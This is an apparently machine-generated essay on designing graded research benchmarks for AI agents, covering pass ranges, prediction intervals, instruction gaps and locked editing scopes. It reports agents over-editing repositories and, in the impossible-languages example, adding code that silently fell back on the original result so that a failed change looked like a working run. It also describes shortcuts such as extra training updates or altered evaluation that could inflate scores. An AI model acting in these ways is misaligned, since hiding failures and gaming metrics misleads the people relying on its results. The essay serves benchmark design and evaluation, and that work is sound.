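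Many experiments take too long to run for every submission. Designers can train for fewer steps, use less data or choose a smaller model, but any of these may change what the experiment tests. For example, one RExBench task involves retraining a model without early stopping. If the designers cut training to a few hundred steps, it might end before early stopping could take effect. The runs with and without early stopping would then give the same result, and an agent that changed nothing would pass.

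Kim and colleagues tested AutoExperiment's shortened experiments by grading 92 attempts with both the short and full versions. Of the attempts that passed the short version, 96% also passed the full one, and about 95% of those that passed the full version also passed the short one. With this sample size, that means only two or three disagreements in each direction. But all the attempts were by GPT-4o on tasks with one function missing. A stronger agent may make subtler mistakes, such as a learning rate that goes wrong only late in training, and short runs are more likely to miss these.

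In MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues instead require a scaled-down experiment to rank the existing methods in the same order as the published results. They keep the original size where possible and otherwise shrink the experiment as little as they can. If a paper reports that optimizer A beats B and B beats C, but B comes first on a smaller model, they cannot use that model, because an agent might do well on it with an optimizer that would lose at full size. All 140 tasks together take 704.7 hours on H100 GPUs, or about five hours per task.

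This rule is sensible, but it is a weak test when there are few baselines. Three methods can be ranked in six ways, so a small experiment that produced only noise would match the published order one time in six. With five methods, the chance falls to one in 120. The rule also covers only existing methods, and an agent's new method may behave differently as models grow.

Salunkhe and colleagues look for the setup in each paper that needs the least compute but still supports the main claim, rather than inventing a smaller experiment. One of the papers they use presents SharpZO, a method for adapting models that connect images and text. The target is its published accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, with 16 training examples per class. Reusing a published experiment is probably the safest approach when a suitable one exists, because the designers can check their own run against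 a published number. Salunkhe and colleagues also fix the target and the pass criterion before any agent runs, so the agents' results cannot influence the standard.

A run can be much shorter if the designers only want to know whether the code works. DeployBench includes AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently. The test trains a model on 64 examples for three steps, then looks for a file that only the method's distinctive component writes. The file is good evidence that the environment can run the method, though the model's accuracy after three steps would mean very little.

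### Allowing for chance

If the reference solution always gives the same answer, designers can require an exact match. They still have to decide how many digits to compare, because too strict a rule fails correct work, as happened in some of CORE-Bench's grading errors.

For results that vary between runs, Edwards and colleagues ran the reference solution five times with different seeds. They set the pass range at the mean plus or minus two standard deviations. If the five accuracies were 79.6%, 79.8%, 80.0%, 80.2% and 80.4%, the mean would be 80.0% and the standard deviation 0.32 percentage points, so a submission would pass if it scored between 79.4% and 80.6%.

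Two standard deviations are often said to cover 95% of results. That is true for normally distributed results (those that follow a bell curve) if the true mean and standard deviation are known. Five runs give only estimates of both. A *prediction interval* is a range that allows for this uncertainty and has a stated chance of containing the next result. After *n* runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, it is

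*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

The value of *t* comes from Student's t-distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution when there are few runs. For five runs and a 95% chance, *t* is 2.776, and multiplying it by √1.2 gives 3.04. The range therefore needs to extend about three standard deviations on each side of the mean, or 79.0% to 81.0% in the example.

The same formula also gives the chance that a sixth correct run falls within two standard deviations. Dividing 2 by √1.2 gives 1.83, and the t-distribution for five runs puts 86% of results within that distance. The table repeats both calculations for other numbers of runs:

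| Runs of the reference solution | Chance that another correct run falls within ±2 standard deviations | Standard deviations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 4.97 |
| 5 | 86% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 91% | 2.37 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.14 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1. Some software, including the Python library NumPy, defaults to dividing by *n*. With five runs, that lowers the 86% to 82%.

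The 86% is also an average over many possible sets of five runs. About 9% of the time, five runs will have a standard deviation less than half the true value, and the range will then contain at most about 68% of correct results. In a benchmark with twelve such tasks, this would happen to about one. Designers set the range only once, so every agent that attempts that task would be judged against the same range, which is too narrow.

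Tasks with several results are even harder to pass. If all three WinoDict results had to fall within their ranges, and each had an independent 86% chance of doing so, a correct submission would pass only 63% of the time. The three results probably rise and fall together somewhat, which would make the pass rate higher.

#### RExBench's record

Despite these odds, Edwards and colleagues report that their ranges never failed a correct submission or passed an incorrect one. Finding out that a failed attempt was correct requires reading its code, and they closely reviewed the two best agents, which ran on Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5. These agents passed 36 times in total without hints. If every result had varied independently, about six more correct attempts should have fallen outside the range.

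This is partly because some tasks have exact answers, and probably also because of how the seeds were handled. Edwards and colleagues varied the seed when setting the range but fixed it where they could when grading. A correct submission that uses its random numbers in the same order as the reference solution will nearly reproduce one of the reference runs. If that run was one of the original five, the submission will pass, because no number in a set of five can be more than 1.79 sample standard deviations from the set's mean.

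The ranges were also very narrow, and wrong submissions tended to miss them by a lot. RExBench's record is therefore good evidence that its rule works for its own tasks. Designers who cannot fix the seeds should use about three standard deviations or run the reference solution more times. Ten runs of a six-hour experiment take 60 hours of GPU time, which is reasonable for a task that many agents will attempt.

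Running one expert's code with different seeds shows how much its results vary, but another correct program may have a slightly different average, and more runs cannot correct for that difference. Edwards and colleagues reduce such differences through the instructions, for example by telling agents to use a standard library's correlation function instead of writing their own.

### Percentage margins and control conditions

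Kim and colleagues use a simpler rule in AutoExperiment, where each result must be within 5% of the reference. Designers can apply it without repeated runs, but the width of the range then doesn't depend on how much the result varies. For a reference accuracy of 80%, the range is 76% to 84%, more than six times as wide as the range of two standard deviations in the earlier example.

The width of the pass range also depends on how the designers express the result. An accuracy of 80% is the same as an error rate of 20%, but a 5% relative tolerance is four points for the accuracy and only one for the error rate. A submission with 78% accuracy would therefore pass if the task is scored on accuracy but fail if it is scored on error rate.

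A wide margin is most harmful when an experiment has a control condition. For example, if the reference solution scores 80% in the main run and 78% in the control, the factor under study adds two percentage points.

| | Reference | Pass range at 5% | Submission A | Submission B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 80% | 76% to 84% | 78% | 79% |
| Control | 78% | 74.1% to 81.9% | 80% | 79% |
| Difference | +2 points | −5.9 to +9.9 points | −2 points | 0 points |

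Both submissions pass. Submission A reverses the finding, and submission B finds no effect at all, perhaps because its code never applied the change.

Some edits in RExBench had no effect. One task asks the agent to add a measure of program complexity to a code translation experiment. GPT-5 misused the library that computes the measure, and its code defaulted to zero whenever it found nothing. The script ran normally and produced the same numbers as the original paper. RExBench's narrow pass range exposed the mistake, but a range wide enough to include the original result would have hidden it. Before releasing a task, designers should run the unmodified code wherever it can produce a result and check that the result falls outside the pass range.

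When an experiment is meant to measure the difference between two conditions, designers should set a pass range for that difference. If the results for the two conditions vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.32 points, the standard deviation of their difference is 0.45 points (0.32 × √2). A 95% prediction interval based on five pairs of runs would then extend from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so submissions A and B would both fail.

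If the results varied twice as much, the interval would run from −0.7 to 4.7 points and include zero, so a single pair of runs would be too noisy to distinguish a real effect from none. The instruction could instead ask the agent to run five seeds and report the average difference. This would narrow the interval to between 0.4 and 3.6 points, but grading would take five times as much compute.

### Using the authors' code as the reference

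*FrontierCS 2* describes a way to get a reference solution without writing one. The designers find the code for a paper's main contribution, delete only that code from the repository, and keep a private patch that restores it. The reference solution therefore already works in the repository, on the data or inputs the paper used. All but one of the benchmark's 48 tasks come from papers in this way.

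One of these papers presents SVG-EAR, a method for generating video faster. Video models spend most of their time on *attention*, a calculation that relates each part of a video to the others. SVG-EAR groups similar parts into clusters, calculates the most important relationships exactly and estimates the rest from the clusters' averages. The designers removed the class that manages this process, along with three of its routines. The rest of the program still calls the missing functions, and the agent has to write them.

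The agent's version must be faster than the authors' and produce video of nearly the same quality. On every test clip, it has to meet four limits:

- It takes at most 0.96 times as long as the authors' version.
- Its PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel accuracy in decibels, is within 0.25 of the authors' value.
- Its SSIM, which compares the structure of images, is within 0.01.
- Its LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people, is within 0.005.

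The quality limits are tight, since a 0.25-decibel change in PSNR corresponds to a change of about 6% in the average squared error of the pixels. Designers who copy these limits should apply them in one direction only, so that a video can't fail for being more accurate.

The 4% speed requirement is probably meant to stop agents from passing because of small variations in timing. It also makes contamination less of a problem. The authors' code is public, so a model may have seen it in training, but an agent that reproduced it from memory would be no faster than the reference and would fail. In AutoExperiment, by contrast, an agent that remembered a missing function could pass by reproducing it.

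Such careful measurement takes a lot of compute. An agent can submit up to 25 trial versions of SVG-EAR before its final one, and the benchmark reserves four H100 GPUs for up to 91 hours each to score them all.

None of the 12 agents tested in October 2026 passed the task, though each had only one attempt. GPT-6 Astra came closest. It kept the original method's general design but regularly measured the error of its estimates, whereas the original only predicts that error. Its version was faster than the original on every clip and, on average, closer to the output of full attention. It failed because two clips missed the image-quality limits.

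Passing a task can be much harder than meeting any single limit if every clip must meet every limit. With ten clips and four limits, a program with an independent 99% chance of meeting each limit on each clip would pass only 67% of the time. Designers can measure this risk by running the reference solution repeatedly and counting how often it stays within its own quality limits.

However, a reference solution cannot show that a task is possible if the agent has to beat it. In RExBench, the expert's code passes by design, so at least one solution exists. But the original SVG-EAR code would fail the SVG-EAR task, which requires code that is 4% faster. On 16 of the 48 tasks in *FrontierCS 2*, no agent passed, and without a passing solution it is hard to tell which of these are very difficult and which are impossible.

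## Writing the instruction: fixed parameters, required edits and control conditions

A reference solution contains many more decisions than its author would think to mention. Some define the experiment, such as which model to test, while others just reflect how the author happened to write the code. The instruction has to include every decision that affects the result, ideally without giving away the solution.

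Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe a well-formed coding task as a set of nested behaviours. The tests check only behaviour that the instruction requires. The reference solution does everything the instruction requires, and also makes some incidental choices that the instruction leaves open:

tests ⊆ instruction ⊆ reference solution

Experimental results such as accuracy can depend on incidental choices that the instruction leaves open, so an agent may follow the instruction perfectly and still get a different number. Designers who grade by comparing results therefore have to find those choices and deal with each one.

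### The WinoDict instruction

Edwards and colleagues published the full instruction for RExBench's WinoDict task. The puzzles come from *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022). In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they plested violence". The prompt defines "plest" as being scared of something, and the model has to work out that "they" are the councilmen. The RExBench version might replace "plested" with a real word such as "painted" but keep the same definition. The table sorts the instruction's main clauses by function.

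| Function | Content of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Giving an existing word a new meaning is harder than learning an invented word, and the existing word's frequency may matter too |
| Fixed parameters | Gemma 2 9B; the Winograd set of puzzles; five worked examples per prompt; the template that puts the definition last; four word lists ranked by frequency; the cut-offs for common and rare words; two named libraries for inflecting words |
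| Required edits | New code that draws a real word of the right part of speech, inflects it to match the original word and saves the new datasets |
| Control conditions | Common words, rare words and words of any frequency, with everything else in the repository unchanged |
| Outputs | One script that runs without any further input, and three result files with set names |

The cut-offs are the top and bottom 20% of the lists for nouns, verbs and adverbs, and the top and bottom 35% for adjectives. The instruction also gives the model's exact location on the grading machine and warns that the agent may not be able to see it. Without that warning, an agent might conclude that the model is missing and switch to another one.

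The original paper shows why the fixed parameters need fixing. Eisenschlos and colleagues tested PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, under several conditions. Each row below the first changes one choice:

| Condition | Accuracy of PaLM-540B |
|---|---|
| Winograd puzzles, five worked examples, definition last | 78.6% |
| No worked examples | 65.9% |
| Definition before the puzzle | 72.2% |
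| Puzzles from WinoGrande, a similar dataset | 68.5% |

All of these are reasonable ways to run the experiment. If the instruction left any of these choices open, the grader would probably fail some agents only because they chose differently from the designers.

The control conditions work because all three datasets use the same puzzles and definitions. Eisenschlos and colleagues found that accuracy was 12% lower in relative terms on the quarter of the Winograd puzzles with the longest definitions. Each puzzle has the same definition whichever word it uses, so definition length cannot explain a difference in accuracy between common and rare words.

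However, the required outputs test only part of the hypothesis. The main claim is about how existing words compare with invented ones, but all three result files cover only existing words. Testing the claim would take a fourth run, with invented words on Gemma 2 9B. The original paper has no result for this model because it tested only PaLM and GPT-3 models. An agent could therefore pass the task without producing the evidence needed to judge the main claim.

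Eisenschlos and colleagues had already made a version of the missing comparison. When they gave existing words new meanings, PaLM-540B scored 75.6% on the Winograd puzzles, compared with 78.6% for invented words. On WinoGrande, the scores were 60.4% and 68.5%. The newest part of the RExBench task is therefore the effect of frequency, which the three files measure. The designers could cover the whole hypothesis by asking for a fourth file. The reference solution takes about 30 minutes for three groups, so the extra run should add about ten minutes.

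### What the instruction leaves open

The biggest gap in the instruction is how to choose the replacement words. The agent must build lists of candidates and sample from them, but the instruction doesn't specify a seed, whether two puzzles may share a word, or how many sets of words to draw for each frequency group. Eisenschlos and colleagues averaged their results over five sets of invented words, and an agent could reasonably do the same.

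The choice of words can change the result. In the original tests without worked examples, the standard deviation across the five sets was between 0.6 and 2.5 percentage points for the three sizes of PaLM. There are only 180 Winograd puzzles, so each changed answer changes the accuracy by more than half a point. Gemma 2 9B may be more or less sensitive than PaLM, but the words probably make some difference.

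Several smaller gaps are easier to close:

| Choice left open | Could it change the result? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Which words the script draws | Yes | Draw new words for each run that sets the pass range |
| How many sets of words to average | Yes, because an average varies less than a single set | State the number |
| What to do when a word lacks the needed form | Yes, if the script drops the puzzle | Tell the agent to draw another word |
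| Whether a word can replace itself | Slightly | Exclude the original word |
| Which spelling to use, such as "dreamed" or "dreamt" | Probably not | Check, then leave it free |
| How to arrange the numbers inside the result files | No, but the grader may not find them | Name the fields |
| Which source files to edit | No | Leave it free |

A replacement word that lacks the needed form could cause the most serious problem. If the original word is "larger" and the script draws "careful", the correct form is "more careful", which is two words. One program might draw a new word and another might drop the puzzle. If rare words cause this problem more often than common ones, dropping puzzles will leave different puzzles in each group. The comparison would then no longer be controlled, because the groups would differ in more than word frequency.

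These gaps do not seem to have made the task impossible. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, using the OpenHands scaffold without hints, passed it in seven of 15 attempts in total. Twelve of the 15 programs ran, so more than half of those that ran produced results within the pass range. An agent that reuses the repository's own code for running the model will also get many unstated details right by default.

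RExBench's dataset page offers the instructions and original code on request, but the project withholds the reference solutions and pass ranges to keep them out of models' training data, so nobody outside it can see how the WinoDict solution samples its words. This precaution is sensible, but it means that the designers have to do a particularly careful audit themselves.

### A procedure for finding ambiguities

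Careful reading will catch some gaps in the instruction, but an author who already knows the intended experiment tends to fill in others without noticing. Repeated revision by several people, as in RExBench, helps, but research on data analysis suggests it may not be enough.

In that research, many analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a study in which 29 teams analysed one soccer dataset and disagreed about the size and statistical significance of an effect. In another, 73 teams tested a claim about social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents given the same data, hypothesis and quantity to estimate also reached sharply different conclusions. The differences came from choices such as the type of regression and the number of other variables to include.

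An instruction can look complete when it isn't, because a reviewer who imagines one sensible experiment has no reason to look for others. Research reports can likewise look reasonable when each is read on its own. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reported opposite conclusions, but 86% of their reports passed an independent AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts.

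It is therefore safer to start from the code of the reference solution:

1. List every choice in the code, including each number, each library function and its default settings, the order of random draws, and the treatment of awkward cases.
2. Cross out the choices that an agent can find in the instruction, the paper or the repository.
3. Replace each remaining choice with another reasonable one, rerun the experiment and see how far the result moves.
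4. Fix the choice in the instruction, leave it free because it cannot move the result, or widen the pass range to cover the alternatives.
5. Give the instruction to people or agents who have not seen the reference solution, and compare their choices with the list.

The reruns are practical for a short experiment. Testing a dozen choices in the WinoDict task, at 30 minutes per run, would take about six hours on one A100. If each run took six hours, the same check would take three days, so designers might test only the choices that seem most likely to matter.

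Fixing a choice in the instruction is usually best when the choice has no scientific interest. Widening the pass range suits inherently random choices, but it also lets more faulty programs pass. If a choice has several good answers that lead to very different results, no reasonable range will cover them all, so the designers have to fix the choice even if they would rather let the agent decide.

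#### Example: a correlation function

The ready-made correlation function that Edwards and colleagues required comes from SciPy, a scientific library. It calculates the *Pearson correlation*, a measure of how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. For pairs of values *x* and *y* with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, the correlation is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

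An instruction to compute a correlation has to name the type, because different types can give quite different answers. If *x* takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and *y* takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the Pearson correlation is 0.80. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values, is 1.00.

Naming the library matters less, because any two correct programs for the Pearson correlation will give the same result apart from rounding. Its main benefit is preventing bugs. In NumPy, another common library, the covariance function divides by *n* − 1 by default, while the standard deviation function divides by *n*. A program that combines the two without correcting for this gets 1.00 for the five points above, instead of 0.80. With 1,000 points the error would be less than 0.001, which might still matter if the pass range is very narrow. SciPy's function avoids the problem,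 and naming it doesn't undermine the test, since these tasks aren't meant to test whether an agent can program a correlation.

#### Using agents to find gaps

Independent attempts at a task can reveal choices that its designers never thought of. Miao and colleagues propose Agentic Bootstrap, in which many agents analyse the same data and log their choices. This gives an estimate of how often reasonable choices would lead to a result as extreme as the reported one. Benchmark designers could borrow the method by giving a draft instruction to ten agents and comparing their logs to find the choices it leaves open.

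The comparison should not rely only on a standard checklist of seeds, models and datasets. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study in which Bertran and colleagues sorted AI analysts' decisions into a fixed list of categories. About a third of the 1,120 recorded items did not fit any category, and in one example a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

Agents can also agree with one another but differ from the reference solution. Yao and colleagues found this in a task about writing a program's output to a file. The reference solution handles file paths that contain a colon, but many agents' programs don't, and the instruction doesn't clearly require this. Yao and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a fault in the instruction rather than in the agents' code. If the instruction leaves a choice open and most capable agents choose differently from the reference solution, the designers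 should probably add a sentence to the instruction or change the reference.

Designers can also test whether a clause is needed by removing it and seeing what agents do. In *AM-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol turns each complete task into six vaguer versions, for instance by deleting the goal or making it unclear which files the request refers to. The deleted information must not be available elsewhere, such as in a tool's output. A designer could delete the clause about five worked examples from the WinoDict instruction and give the rest to several agents. The clause has to stay if their choices vary, but it is harmless and unnecessary if they all still use five because the repository defaults to five.

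### A constructed example

The following example is invented. A repository contains a trained model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, along with 1,000 reviews for testing it. A researcher suggests an experiment:

> **Draft 1.** See whether typos confuse the classifier.

This cannot be graded automatically. One programmer might put a single typo in each review and another might put one in every sentence. It also has no comparison, and almost any classifier will do somewhat worse on damaged text. The designer makes the idea more specific:

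> **Draft 2.** Test whether typos in opinion words, such as "great" or "boring", reduce accuracy more than typos in other words.

Now there is a hypothesis and a control condition. Both versions of the reviews will contain the same number of typos, so a difference in accuracy should come from which words have them. But two experts would still get different numbers, because the draft doesn't define a typo or an opinion word. The designer adds some fixed parameters:

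> **Draft 3.** Use the trained model without retraining it. In one copy of the test reviews, misspell two words in each review that are listed in `opinion_words.txt`. In another copy, misspell two words in each review that are not listed in that file. Misspell a word by swapping its second and third letters. Report the model's accuracy on each copy.

The designer writes a reference solution and gets an accuracy of 81.0% for typos in opinion words. A colleague who has seen only Draft 3 gets 83.5%. They compare their programs and find two differences. Swapping the second and third letters of "good" leaves the word unchanged, and the colleague's program counted this as a typo while the designer's chose another word. Some reviews also contain only one opinion word. The designer's program left these reviews out, and the colleague's misspelled the one word it could find. Neither program breaks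 any rule in the draft. The next version closes both gaps and specifies the output:

> **Draft 4.** Test whether the classifier's accuracy falls more when typos are in opinion words than in other words. Use the trained model in `model/` without retraining it. Make two altered copies of `test.csv`. In each review, misspell two words that are listed in `opinion_words.txt` for one copy, and two that are not listed there for the other. Misspell a word by swapping its second and third letters, and choose at random among the words that this changes. Leave a review out of both copies if it has fewer than two such words of either kind. `run.sh` must create both copies, test the model on each and write `results.json`, with the two accuracies in percent under the names `opinion` and `other`.

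The random choice of words can still change the result. The designer therefore runs the reference solution ten times with different seeds, rather than listing exactly which words to misspell, which would do much of the agent's work. Accuracy is on average 6.0 percentage points lower for typos in opinion words, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A 95% prediction interval gives a pass range of 4.8 to 7.2 points for the difference. An agent whose typos had no effect would get a difference near zero and fail.

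Draft 4 also doesn't specify whether "Great" at the start of a sentence matches "great" in the list. The designer runs the reference solution both ways, finds that the difference in accuracy changes by less than 0.1 points, and leaves the choice to the agent.

The drawback of the clearer instruction is that the experiment can no longer misspell "good", one of the most common opinion words. Deleting the second letter would not solve this, since it produces "god", a different word rather than a typo. The designer has to judge whether the experiment still tests the original idea well enough. It probably does here, but a series of such small clarifications can gradually make an interesting question dull.

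### Whether a clear instruction removes the research

One could object that the designer did the most interesting work between Draft 1 and Draft 4. The designer used judgement to choose a control condition and to notice the problem with "good", and the agent receives the answers to both. The objection applies equally to RExBench, whose agents never have to turn a vague suggestion into an experiment.

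Edwards and colleagues accept this drawback because automatic grading requires it, but they described the method only at a high level, so an agent still has to study the repository and make its own plan. They generally left the agent to find information that was in the paper or README, but supplied settings that appeared in neither. They also did not tell agents which source files to edit, except in a separate experiment with hints.

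This is a good defence of RExBench as a test of implementation. The tasks were hard for the agents of 2025 even with a page of instructions, so the instructions did not give away the whole solution. But a task can be hard without requiring much research judgement, and many failures came from ordinary programming mistakes. The studies of data analysts also suggest that the missing stage can change a study's conclusion, even when the data and hypothesis stay the same. Edwards and colleagues themselves warn that a high score would not be enough to show that an agent can produce reliable research code.

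The skills also differ in kind. In ARE-bench, Lin and colleagues label setting up a controlled experiment as analysis and application, and deriving a research method as creation and planning. RExBench mostly tests analysis and application. A benchmark could test some creation and planning by first giving the agent Draft 2 and asking it to list the choices it would make. Experts could grade the list, and the agent would then receive Draft 4 for the automatically graded part. This would bring back some human grading, but reading a short list of choices takes much less time than reviewing a whole project.

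### Over-editing

Agents may also ignore parts of a clear instruction. The WinoDict instruction tells them to "keep all aspects of the original repository unchanged unless explicitly specified above". A general clause like this covers choices that the designers forgot to list, but Edwards and colleagues found that their strongest agents still often changed more than the task required, which is called *over-editing*.

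In a task that tests whether language models do better when they read a question twice, Claude 4 Sonnet changed an extra field in a settings file, and the experiment used that field as part of the model's input. In a task about sorting annotations, GPT-5 changed the path of an output file, so the evaluation scripts could not find its results. Edits like these caused many of the errors that needed more than a small local repair.

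Some unrequested code also hid mistakes. In a task about learning impossible languages, agents running on Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 both misused a library for handling sentence structure. The resulting error should have stopped the program, but the agents had added code that caught it and used the original paper's sentence structure instead, so the program ran to the end without making the change that the experiment was about. In an experiment, it is usually better for the program to crash, although falling back on a default value can be good practice in a commercial product that has to keep running.

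The clause did not prevent over-editing in these cases, but we can't tell whether it had any effect because Edwards and colleagues did not run the same tasks without it. Other researchers have made that comparison on ordinary programming tasks, with mixed results.

#### Evidence from small repairs

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions. Because they knew what they had changed, they also knew the smallest possible repair. They measured excess editing as

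*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

Here *C* is the function with the bug, *M* is the model's repair and *G* is the known repair. The distance *d* is the number of tokens (words and symbols in the code) that must change to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. For a 100-token function where the known repair changes one token and the model's repair changes 21, *E* is 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.20.

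Over-editing was common even in repairs that worked. One bug needed only a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, average excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131. It fell in all 50 model settings they tried, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. A general request to preserve the original code is therefore worth including in the instruction, although about two-thirds of the excess remained.

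#### Evidence from whole repositories

The clause seems to help less in a full repository. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) studied 28 systems that fix real software problems. The median system's successful patches contained more than twice as many changes as the developers' own, and prompts asking for minimal changes hardly reduced this. Luo and colleagues link the larger patches to how the systems work, including repeated rounds of revision. They also tried several existing methods of shrinking finished patches, including prompts, but these reduced the number of problems solved by 49 to 217.

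A large patch can contain little unneeded code. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) divided the patches of 18 models into blocks, removed one block at a time and reran the tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 software problems, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but most of the extra edits added tests or documentation. About 11% of the models' code blocks were unneeded, compared with about 14% of the developers'. In a second check with extra behavioural tests, the models did 4.5 percentage points worse than the developers, so it is unclear which group over-edits more.

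On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that involve building new features, about 20% of the agents' code was unneeded, roughly the same share as in the developers' code. This higher figure may be the better guide for research benchmarks, because a new experiment is probably closer to a new feature than to a bug fix. It is an upper limit, since some of the code counted as unneeded may do something useful that the tests don't check.

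On SWE-bench Verified, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour, which is the more worrying result for experiments. Many such changes affect only unusual inputs and may never matter in practice. But a small change to a prompt or a data filter can affect every measurement in an experiment without causing any test to fail.

#### Writing a more specific clause

Designers can improve on the general clause by naming the parts of the repository most likely to affect the result. For WinoDict, these would include the prompt template, the scoring code and the method of choosing worked examples. Designers can also tell the agent what to do when the task seems to require a forbidden change. *FML-bench* gives the agent a list of read-only files and tells it to find another route, such as writing a separate module, if it would otherwise have to change one. Another useful clause would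 tell the agent to let the program stop on an error and never to substitute a default result.

The instruction could also ask the agent to review its own patch before submitting it, which takes little extra work. Goel and colleagues had models justify every change and drop those they could not justify. About 66% of the dropped code blocks were unneeded, but the models found only about 36% of the unneeded code, and their deletions broke 1.8% of the working patches.

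Specific clauses also make failures easier to interpret. If the instruction prohibits changes to a scoring function and an agent changes it anyway, the agent has clearly made a mistake. If the only relevant clause covers "all aspects of the repository", the agent may have made the change because the new experiment seemed to require it. Designers can also block edits to the most important files, as Lyu and colleagues do in MLS-Bench with an editing tool that changes only permitted code.

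## Limiting edits so that an improvement can be attributed

An unrequested edit can help an agent succeed when the task is to beat a baseline, whereas it usually makes the agent fail a task with one right answer. Suppose an image classifier reaches 80% accuracy after ten epochs (full passes through the training data), and the instruction asks for a better loss function, the formula for the error that training reduces. An agent writes a new loss, trains for 30 epochs and reaches 84%. If the old loss reaches 83% after 30 epochs, the new one accounts for only one of the four extra points.

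The score could have risen for several reasons, and each calls for a different control:

| Source of the gain | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A better method | A new loss function | None, since the task is meant to reward this |
| More training | 30 epochs instead of ten | Lock the settings that all methods share |
| A larger model | Twice as many layers | Reject models above a size limit |
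| A different evaluation | Testing on easier images | Make the evaluation code read-only |

### Locking everything except the method

Lyu and colleagues use all three controls in MLS-Bench, where each task asks for an improvement to one component of a machine-learning system. The prompt labels every file as read-only or as editable between two line numbers, and the evaluation code is always read-only. The agent also sees the code and scores of the baselines. It may take up to 20 actions, including at most three test runs, and then submits one of the versions it has tested.

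Settings are harder to divide into locked and free than files are, because designers have to decide separately for each research question. Lyu and colleagues lock the number of epochs and the batch size (how many examples the model processes per update) for both the agent and the baselines, since these affect every method. They leave a setting free if it belongs to the method. For example, the learning-rate schedule, which controls how large the updates are at each stage of training, is free in a task about designing an optimizer but locked in a task about defending image classifiers.

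One task is exempt from the locking rule. In it, the agent trains a language model to keep working after its weights are rounded to a few bits, and may change both the batch size and the number of training steps, possibly because the baselines need different amounts of training. An agent could therefore improve its result by training for longer. The task's read-only evaluation code also made one result hard to explain. GPT-5.4's method learned a scale for rounding the weights, but the final evaluation ignored that scale and calculated a new one. The expert reviewers could not tell whether the method or the recalculation caused the poor results.

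If a task lets the agent change the model, the evaluator counts the model's trainable parameters and rejects any submission above a limit. Lyu and colleagues removed this limit on four tasks in image generation and reinforcement learning. Average scores did not consistently rise, but some oversized models beat the best human method. The parameter limit does not restrict computation, because a network can run the same layers several times without adding parameters. Only the time limit restricts that.

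### How wide the editable scope should be

An editable scope that is too wide leaves room for shortcuts, while one that is too narrow excludes good methods. Lyu and colleagues make the scope just wide enough to implement every established strong method for the problem. They require every rewritten baseline to reach its published performance, which also tests the scope, since a shortfall could mean that the scope leaves out something the method needs or that the surrounding code has a fault.

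The task of defending image classifiers is an example. An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing an image so slightly that a person would not notice. In this task, the attacker may change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, ε. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which trains the model on attacked images. The agent must find a training procedure that raises accuracy under attack without lowering it on ordinary images.

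Lyu and colleagues supply five existing methods, and each needs access to particular parts of the code:

| Method | What it does | What it must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Trains on ordinary images | Nothing |
| PGD-AT | Moves each pixel in small steps that increase the model's error, keeps the total change within ε, and trains on the result | How the program creates the training images |
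| TRADES | Also penalises the model if its predictions for the ordinary and attacked images differ | The attack and the loss |
| MART | Gives more weight to images that the model classifies with less confidence | The loss |
| AWP with TRADES | Attacks the model's weights as well as the images | The weights, during each training step |

The agent can edit one block of code, which receives a batch of images, attacks them, calculates the loss and updates the model. All five methods fit inside this block. If the agent could edit only the loss, it could not write PGD-AT, which has to create new images, or AWP, which needs access to the model's weights. The data loading, the network's architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the attacks used for testing are read-only because none of the methods needs to change them.

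The rule still leaves a gap in this task. The number of epochs is locked, but the editable block contains the command that updates the model. An agent could repeat that command several times per batch, with much the same effect as training for more epochs, though the time limit restricts how many extra updates it can run. Designers could close the gap by counting updates or by moving the command into the read-only code. Moving it might make AWP impossible to implement, so they would have to rerun the baselines to check.

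### Testing on several datasets and scales

Even when code is locked, an agent can find a method that works on only one dataset. MLS-Bench therefore tests each submission in at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, architecture or model size. A high score in one setting cannot fully make up for failure in another.

The adversarial training task has four settings: a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), two larger networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and one of those two networks on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes). Qwen 3.6 Plus submitted a variant of TRADES with the loss

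*L* = *C* + *w* × *A* + 6 × *w* × *K*

Here *C* is the error on ordinary images, *A* is the error on attacked images and *K* measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. The weight *w* is larger for images on which the attack lowers the model's confidence. Among the methods from the five models tested, Qwen's did worst on MNIST and best on both CIFAR datasets, so its rank would depend on which of these datasets a benchmark used.

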